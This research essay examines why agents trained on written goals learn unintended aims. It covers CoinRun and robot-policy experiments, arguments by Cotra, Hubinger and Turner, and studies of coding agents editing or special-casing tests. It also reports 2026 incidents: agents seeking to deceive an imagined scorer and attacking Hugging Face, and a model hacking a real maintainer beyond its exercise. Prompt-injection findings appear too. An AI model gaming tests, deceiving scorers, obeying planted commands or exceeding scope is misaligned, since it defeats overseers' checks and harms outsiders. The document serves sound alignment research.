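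Even a sentence that is unambiguous to an English speaker may not help the agent. Kim and colleagues' sentence named the coin but not the end of the level. Suppose the designer had written "get the coin, even if it is not at the end of the level". If the coin is at the end of every training level, the agent can treat this sentence as another signal to run right.

More exact wording helps only if the policy already maps the words to the right things. "Pick up the cup on the left" is more useful than "pick up the cup" to a policy that can find the left-hand cup. But if a policy has learned that "cup" refers to a place, adding "on the left" gives it another label without correcting that mistake.

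### Training episodes that separate "coin" from "right end"

In the invented CoinRun game, the designer wants episodes that reward finding the coin but not going to its usual place. The table shows how an agent that has learned to go to particular places would do on various additions to its training.

| Added episodes | Agent that goes to the usual place | Separates "coin" from "right end"? |
|---|---|---|
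| New layouts, with both objects in their usual places | Succeeds | No |
| New wordings of "get the coin" | Succeeds | No |
| "Get the gem", with the gem always in a cave | Succeeds once it learns a third place | No |
| "Hit the switch", with only the switch moved | Fails | No, only "switch" from "top of the ladder" |
| "Go to the right-hand end", with the coin there | Succeeds | No |
| "Get the coin", with the coin moved | Fails | Yes |
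| "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", with the coin elsewhere | Fails on the coin | Yes |

Giving both instructions helps only when the coin is away from the end of the level, because they then call for different runs from the same starting point and the agent has to read the instruction to choose between them. When the coin is at the end, both call for the same run, so the agent can treat them as synonyms. If the designer moved the coin but gave only "get the coin" in those levels, the agent could learn to grab any coin it sees, whatever the instruction. Swapping the coin and the switch and giving the instructions for both would also work, since the agent's habit would then lead it to the wrong object.

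A simple formula gives the highest success rate for a policy that chooses a place from the sentence alone. If $x$ is the place where the named object stands, and the policy gets one attempt, the ceiling is

$$\sum_{\ell}p(\ell)\,\max_x p(x\mid\ell).$$

If every object has its own fixed place, an agent that has only learned which place goes with each name can succeed 100% of the time. If each object is equally likely to be in any of ten places, the agent's success rate is 10%. Adding more named goals doesn't lower the agent's maximum success rate unless the objects also move.

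A policy may fail to learn the ordinary meaning of a word even when it can't succeed often from the sentence alone. In Emukpere and colleagues' experiment, each object appeared in three regions, so a policy that used only the sentence could have picked the right region only about a third of the time if the regions were equally common. SmolVLA ended near the object every time in those regions, so it must have been using the scene. Yet it almost never ended near the same objects when they were in the other two regions.

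Chen and colleagues had more success on a real robot arm. They collected 400 demonstrations in one layout and, for comparison, 400 across four layouts in which the same instruction required different reaches. At positions that were in none of the layouts, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the four-layout policy in 30. Including matching demonstrations from different layouts in the same training update raised the four-layout result to 35. In the familiar layout, the three policies succeeded in 40, 37 and 37 of 40 trials, respectively. The number of demonstrations was the same, so the improvement came from what varied between them. The policies and training data differ from those in Emukpere and colleagues' experiment, and it isn't clear which difference explains the better result.

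The policy also has to be able to distinguish the changed scenes from the originals. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back. This changed the required movements but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Adding a shift, or mirroring the scenes from left to right instead, made the two versions easier to tell apart and restored performance.

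Moving one kind of thing in the training scenes may not teach the policy to follow instructions about another. Chen and colleagues added scenes to LIBERO-Spatial that varied the destination's location, but every instruction still asked for the bowl. When they named a new destination, the robot wrongly used the original one in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 before training on the added scenes. When they named a new object, it still picked up the bowl.

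For a designer with thousands of written goals, it therefore matters which words have their objects moved. The policy might learn a general rule from some of them, much as Hill and colleagues' agent handled new negated instructions better after practising negation with more objects. With reinforcement learning, moving an object takes little work because nobody has to demonstrate the new movement. Langosco and colleagues needed to move the coin in only a small share of levels in CoinRun without instructions, but nobody seems to have measured how many named objects have to move before a policy interprets a new name correctly.

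### How much pretrained word meanings help

Pretraining pairs the word "coin" with pictures of coins in many places, so a pretrained model might be able to tell a coin from the right-hand end without learning the difference from the game. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing their method's pretrained CLIP with a smaller model trained from scratch on the game. When the coin was moved, the pretrained version reached 72.4% of the expert's success rate and the other version reached 62.5%. With the coin in its usual place, the figures were 90.3% and 77.1%. Both versions kept about 80% of their usual score when the coin moved, so pretraining seems to have made the agent better overall without making it less dependent on the coin's location.

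In another experiment, agents trained to collect a yellow line in a maze were then asked for a red diagonal line when the maze also contained a yellow gem and a red straight line. An agent with ordinary text input reached 21% of the expert's success rate. The agents guided by CLIP reached 33%, or 38% after tuning. Choosing an object at random would be right a third of the time, so even the best result shows little understanding of the instruction.

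More training in the environment may help an agent act on meanings learned in pretraining. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent that, after seeing a video of someone punching a cow, may punch whatever animal is nearest. When told to look up and punch a tree for wood, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while a version trained on more data first walked to a tree. The paper reports that such errors became less common with scale but leaves careful measurement to future work.

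The $\pi$ models show most clearly what happens to pretrained meanings. All three start from PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose attention from an object's name follows the object when it moves. Zhang and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ kept this ability through its broad robot training, while $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST lost it. The models already differed in this way before all three trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations. Robot training can therefore either erase or preserve a useful word meaning. Although $\pi_{0.5}$ preserved it, its arm still usually followed the habit.

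Some words also keep their meaning better than others. In $\pi_{0.5}$, "alphabet soup" and "butter" direct attention to the right objects, and Pathway-Separated Guidance made the robot reach those objects more often when they were moved. "BBQ sauce" directs attention to the sauce no more than other objects' names do, and guidance didn't help the robot reach the sauce when it swapped places with another object. But when the sauce was only 12 cm from its usual place, guidance raised reaches from 50% to 100%. A test with small movements could therefore suggest that the policy has learned what "BBQ sauce" refers to when it has mostly learned where to start looking.

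## Correlations that hold in every training task

Suppose the designer of the invented CoinRun game has fixed every problem described so far. The coin, the gem and the switch can be anywhere, each level comes with several different instructions, and the agent reliably goes to whatever its instruction names. In training, the only text on the screen was the player's instruction. Now the agent reaches a level where a signpost reads "hit the switch", but the player has asked for the coin. The agent may have learned to follow the player's instructions or to follow any instruction on the screen, because both goals earned full reward in every training level.

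The source of the command is a constant correlation here, meaning a link between reward and some feature that holds in every training task. Write $F$ for the feature. Because it never varies, its entropy is zero, and

$$I(\ell;F)\le H(F)=0.$$

The feature carries no information about the instruction, however many instructions there are. A classifier trained to detect scene shortcuts would therefore miss it, because that check detects only cues that differ between tasks. Adding another thousand goals with the same $F$ wouldn't help either. Someone has to vary the feature itself, which requires thinking of it first. This removes one of the main attractions of training on many goals, that nobody would need to identify the proxy in advance.

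The table gives three examples.

| What never varied | Goals that training can't tell apart | Episode that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Every command came from the legitimate user | Do what the user asks, or do what any command in the input asks | Another command appears in the scene, and obeying it earns nothing |
| No unstated limit was ever at stake | Fetch the mug without breaking anything, or just fetch the mug | The quickest route to the mug breaks a vase, which lowers the reward |
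| The scorer's approval always accompanied reward | Do what the instruction says, or do what the scorer will pay for, given the instruction | The scorer is wrong about the result |

A designer who has thought of the signpost or the vase can add episodes that break the correlation. The scorer is a harder case because its approval is the reward. Pursuing the specified goal and pursuing the scorer's approval earn the same reward whenever the scorer is right. An episode that the scorer misjudges does separate the two goals, but it rewards the policy that seeks approval.

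### What a scoring error teaches

Suppose that in a fraction $e$ of training episodes, some other outcome earns more than the instructed one, by $m$ on average. If a policy can recognize these episodes and exploit them, its advantage over an equally skilful policy that follows the instruction is

$$\mathbb E[r\mid \text{pleases the scorer}]-\mathbb E[r\mid \text{follows the instruction}]=e\,m.$$

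With errors in 2% of episodes and $m=0.5$, the advantage is 0.01. Adding tasks that the scorer judges correctly makes $e$ smaller, but it can't make the advantage negative. Adding more of the rare distinguishing levels helps with an ordinary proxy such as "run right" because the proxy loses some reward on them, whereas here the intended goal loses the reward.

The errors have to be predictable, and no policy can predict a scorer's occasional random scores. A scorer that is only lenient, as RoboReward was with the two drawers, gives neither policy an advantage, although a policy might then drift towards whichever drawer is easier to open. But some errors are systematic and favour the wrong outcome, as when Robometer gave a higher reward for stacking the wrong cube.

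### Cotra's argument

Cotra (2022) argues in *Without specific countermeasures* that training on varied tasks would probably produce a policy that exploits such errors. She imagines a company that trains one powerful neural network to master many difficult tasks at once, such as software development and novel-writing. People rate the network's work, and the ratings serve as the reward. She calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks".

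The argument is that learning such varied tasks would teach a model a great deal about the world, including how people train and rate it. The raters would make systematic mistakes. They might prefer a flattering answer to a true one, or miss a shortcut they would have objected to. A model that predicted these mistakes and acted on its predictions would get higher ratings than one that always did what the raters intended, so training would favour it. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Such a model would look obedient for as long as people could catch and correct it. If it later became able to control its own ratings, obedience would no longer be the best way to get high ones.

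Cotra doubts that more varied training tasks, one of the simple remedies she considers, would be enough. A model that plays the training game would play it on the new tasks too. Her conclusion applies to a developer who takes only basic safety measures, and she allows that better measures could change the outcome.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already asked how task diversity affects the kind of policy that training produces. A policy can store a separate habit for each kind of task, or it can work out for itself, each time, which actions best serve some objective. They call a policy that does the latter a mesa-optimizer. In their simple model, training has a budget of $P$ bits of "optimization power", a measure of how precisely it can select good behaviour. Producing a policy that supplies $x$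 bits of its own while running uses up $f(x)$ of the budget, and training divides the rest among $N$ kinds of task. The total for each kind is

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

As an example with invented values, suppose the training budget is $P=100$ and producing a policy that plans with strength $x$ uses $f(x)=x^2$ of it. The rest is divided equally among the kinds of task to tune separate habits for each, and performance on each kind is $x$ plus its share. The best choice is $x=1$ with two kinds of task and $x=5$ with ten, because each habit gets a smaller share of the budget when there are more of them. Training on a greater variety of tasks therefore favours policies that plan.

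A written goal does not determine which objective the policy plans for. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a policy might build a model of its training objective from information in its input. It could then pursue that objective for its own sake, or only to get through training while aiming at something else. The two cases would look the same during training. Training on thousands of written goals may therefore be a good way to get a policy that reads and plans, without determining whether it plans to satisfy the instruction or the scorer.

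### Why training might produce an obedient policy anyway

Cotra infers what the trained model will aim for from what training rewards. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that inference. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained with reward to eat pizza would count only if it would reliably give up the pizza to get the reward.

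Turner's reason for doubting that training produces such agents lies in how it works. The essay covers model-free policy gradient methods, which include the most common ways of training language models by reinforcement learning. In these methods, the update to the network's weights $\theta$ after an action is roughly

$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell),$$

where $A$ measures how much better things went than expected. Reward determines how strongly training reinforces an action that the policy has already taken. The policy doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it at all. If reading "get the coin" and finding the coin is what led to the reward, training strengthens that.

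On this view, a scoring error doesn't affect what the policy learns until the policy happens to exploit it, so $e$ should include only the errors that the policy finds. A policy that starts out obedient might never find most scoring errors.

This is a good objection to the idea that reward automatically becomes the goal, but it is less effective against the worry about scorers, for two reasons. First, training on thousands of tasks involves an enormous number of attempts, and some will happen to exploit scoring errors. Training then strengthens whatever led to those attempts, which in a capable model may include reasoning about what the checker will accept. Second, a policy can do what the scorer rewards without being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. A coding agent that has learned to make tests pass by any means might do so even if nobody were scoring it.

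Another reply is that following instructions is simpler to learn than maximizing the score, which requires a policy to understand the instruction and also know where the scorer departs from it. If the scorer's errors are rare and have nothing in common, the policy has to learn each one as a separate exception, and the extra reward may be too small for it to learn them all. Pretraining also helps because the data contains many examples of people carrying out requests. Once a model follows instructions well, it earns nearly all the reward, so the remaining errors provide only a weak training signal. An easily learned background cue can hinder the learning of an instruction in much the same way, but here the effect would protect the intended goal.

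The strength of this protection depends on whether the errors have a pattern. A short rule such as "make the result look finished" could cover thousands of errors on tasks with nothing else in common. A pretrained model has already learned about exams, graders and people who cheat. Harder tasks probably make the problem worse, because scorers make more mistakes on them and honest attempts fail more often.

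### Coding agents whose tests contradict the task

Language-model agents provide evidence on this question because developers already train them on many written tasks. For coding tasks, the scorer is often a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the expected results.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains tasks whose tests contradict the instruction. The tasks are adapted from LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has faults to fix in real software projects. A language model altered the tests. In one task, for example, a function should return 2, but the altered test expects 3. In the "conflicting" version, the altered test was added beside the original, so no correct program could pass both. The prompts told agents to put the written description first and not to modify the tests. Any agent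 that passed had broken these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheated.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. On SWE-bench tasks with a single altered test and no original beside it, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, compared with 2.9% on the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a test and returned the output needed to pass it.

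Prompt wording made a large difference on the simpler problems. When the prompt asked for a function matching the specification and forbade changes to the tests, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting tasks. A stricter prompt, which told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed and not to tailor the code to pass it, lowered GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, similarly strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

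The fall to 1% is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal of passing tests. GPT-5 seems instead to have treated passing the tests as part of what the user wanted unless the text clearly ruled it out. GPT-5 and o3 also cheated much less when Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, an option that an agent whose only goal was to pass the tests would have had no reason to use. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

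*ImpossibleBench* therefore shows bad behaviour, and a weak form of what Cotra predicts, but it doesn't establish that the models had learned to seek a scorer's approval. It also can't show where the behaviour came from, because it tested finished models and didn't vary their training. The models are from 2025, but in July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities.

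### What models learn from being rewarded for cheating

A better test of Cotra's argument is to reward cheating on some tasks and then look for a more general aim in others. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing an essay with the words a grader was counting. The models went on to cheat in new settings. When they could choose their grader, they preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave as much reward as possible.

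The models' choice of grader is useful evidence that they learned a goal, because an aim of scoring well would explain the choice and none of the tricks in the training examples would. But the researchers produced this aim by showing the models many cheats, and a model might respond by imitating the sort of character who cheats. The experiment shows that a language model can acquire such a goal from narrow training, but not that ordinary training with an imperfect scorer would produce it.

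MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used a setup closer to ordinary training. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training, that they knew a model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code for AI safety research. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model well behaved in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

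Sabotaging safety research doesn't earn a higher score on a coding task, so a simple goal of pleasing the scorer doesn't explain this behaviour. The model seems to have learned something broader about what kind of system it was. The effects of training on more conversations didn't extend to the agentic tasks, as one would expect if the extra variety left out the feature that mattered.

The same researchers found that changing the instruction could prevent most of this. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated nearly all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This is called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues (2025) illustrated it by training a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt that said the model always spoke Spanish. Without that prompt, the model afterwards answered in English but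 still in capitals. The prompt had already accounted for the Spanish, so the model didn't learn it as a general habit.

Inoculation prompting also makes sense in terms of constant correlations. Normally, when a policy cheats successfully, the scorer rewards something the instruction forbids. If the instruction permits the cheat, the same behaviour both follows the instruction and scores well, so the episode no longer favours a policy that ignores its instructions. The designer corrects the mismatch by changing the instruction rather than the scorer.

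The method removes a reason to learn the wrong goal, but it provides no episodes in which refusing to cheat earns more reward than cheating. The designer also has to expect the cheating, at least in general terms, and a model that has practised cheating remains good at it.

### Agents that worked to satisfy an imagined scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each had to obtain a secret answer using one particular flaw in a program and was warned that any other approach would fail. The permitted approach was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

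According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already worked out how to produce the answer to any of the tasks. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so they could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, which didn't exist. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

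This incident separates several goals that normally go together. An agent whose only goal was the answer would have stopped once it had one, and an agent whose goal was to follow its instructions would have reported that the task was impossible. These agents pursued the approval of a scorer whose existence they had only inferred, using methods they had to invent. Of the evidence here from ordinary use of a model, this incident comes closest to showing a learned goal of satisfying the scorer.

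Many agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, which is odd if they were pursuing only their own scores. The instructions included a statement that other approaches would fail, so the concern with scoring may have come partly from the prompt. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on another AI model to analyse the records, and they didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. It is therefore unknown whether scoring errors during training caused the behaviour.

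### Commands from someone other than the user

A language-model agent receives its user's instructions as text, along with web pages, emails and files. If every command in training came from the legitimate user, training never required the agent to treat a command in an email as part of the email's content rather than as an instruction to follow. This is a practical form of the signpost problem, usually called prompt injection.

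In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) planted commands in the data that agents retrieved while doing ordinary tasks. An agent based on GPT-4 carried them out 24% of the time. Newer models do better but still sometimes fail. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported tests in which attackers succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt and about a third of the time with ten.

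Developers have also tried varying the feature that used to be constant. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which commands from a more trusted and a less trusted source conflicted, and the correct response was to ignore the less trusted source's command. The model became much better at resisting planted commands, including some types absent from this training. Training can therefore weaken a constant correlation of this kind once someone has identified it, and the improvement can extend to some new cases.

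When a model obeys a planted command, the test shows only that it obeyed on that occasion. The model may have mistaken the command's source, or it may have no consistent rule about which sources to obey. The OpenAI incident is even harder to interpret. Agents accepted assignments from other agents that had no authority over them, and in a random sample of 30, nine had received work traceable to a single coordinating agent. Wijk and colleagues mention that the agents may have taken these messages for instructions, and that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. But the agents had similar problems and stood to gain from a shared solution, so they might have joined in even if they recognized the messages as requests.

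### Limits that no task had tested

Instructions leave most limits on the agent's behavior unstated. Someone who asks a robot for a mug doesn't add that it mustn't break a vase on the way. An agent can learn to respect such a limit in training only if some tasks give it a reason to cross the limit and the scoring penalizes it when it does.

UK AISI encountered this problem in July 2026, when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in breaking into a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and it attacked a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people or organizations. The usual safeguards against hacking were off. Cyber Daily reported that the testers hadn't told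 the models not to manipulate people because, in the institute's words, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known more. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue with simulated responses so it could do no harm. They also asked separate copies about the situation directly.

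After about four added statements, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 samples.

The model's answers show that it could infer the limit applied. That inference hardly changed its behaviour, while an explicit prohibition usually worked. A policy would behave roughly this way if training had taught it to obey stated commands but had rarely made unstated limits matter during long tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured completing tasks, and that alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult work. They call their evidence for such causes relatively indirect, since they had no detailed information about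 the training.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which its models had entered real systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. For the incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the record with added signs that the internet was real. At one point in the record, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without the added signs and 88% with them, but it took the harmful course about 45% of the time in both cases. Only an unambiguous statement that the connection led to the public internet stopped the model from continuing on its original route, and in 22% of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated alternative.

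A plain statement of fact therefore stopped the model in Anthropic's replays but not in UK AISI's. One possible reason is that Anthropic put the statement in the latest output the model saw, while UK AISI put its statements in a summary of earlier work. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took before it had to decide.

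| Model's turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder worked at first, but its effect faded within a few turns. This suggests that the model was partly continuing whatever it had already been doing, which Anthropic calls a "momentum effect". If the model had simply learned to complete the task whatever the limits, the reminder should have failed at once. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise.

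In an earlier study, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency. They gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over a long task. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the text. An agent can therefore stop following its instruction during a long task without having learned a different goal in training.

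Training seems able to reduce these problems. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training environments to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had used to dismiss signs that its target was real. Newer models also attacked less in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios by Järviniemi and colleagues. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from respecting the limit and how much from recognizing the test.

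The same ambiguity can arise in training. A developer may vary the right feature by adding thousands of tasks that involve an unstated limit. But if all of those tasks look like tests, "respect the limit" and "respect the limit when this looks like a test" will earn the same reward in every one.
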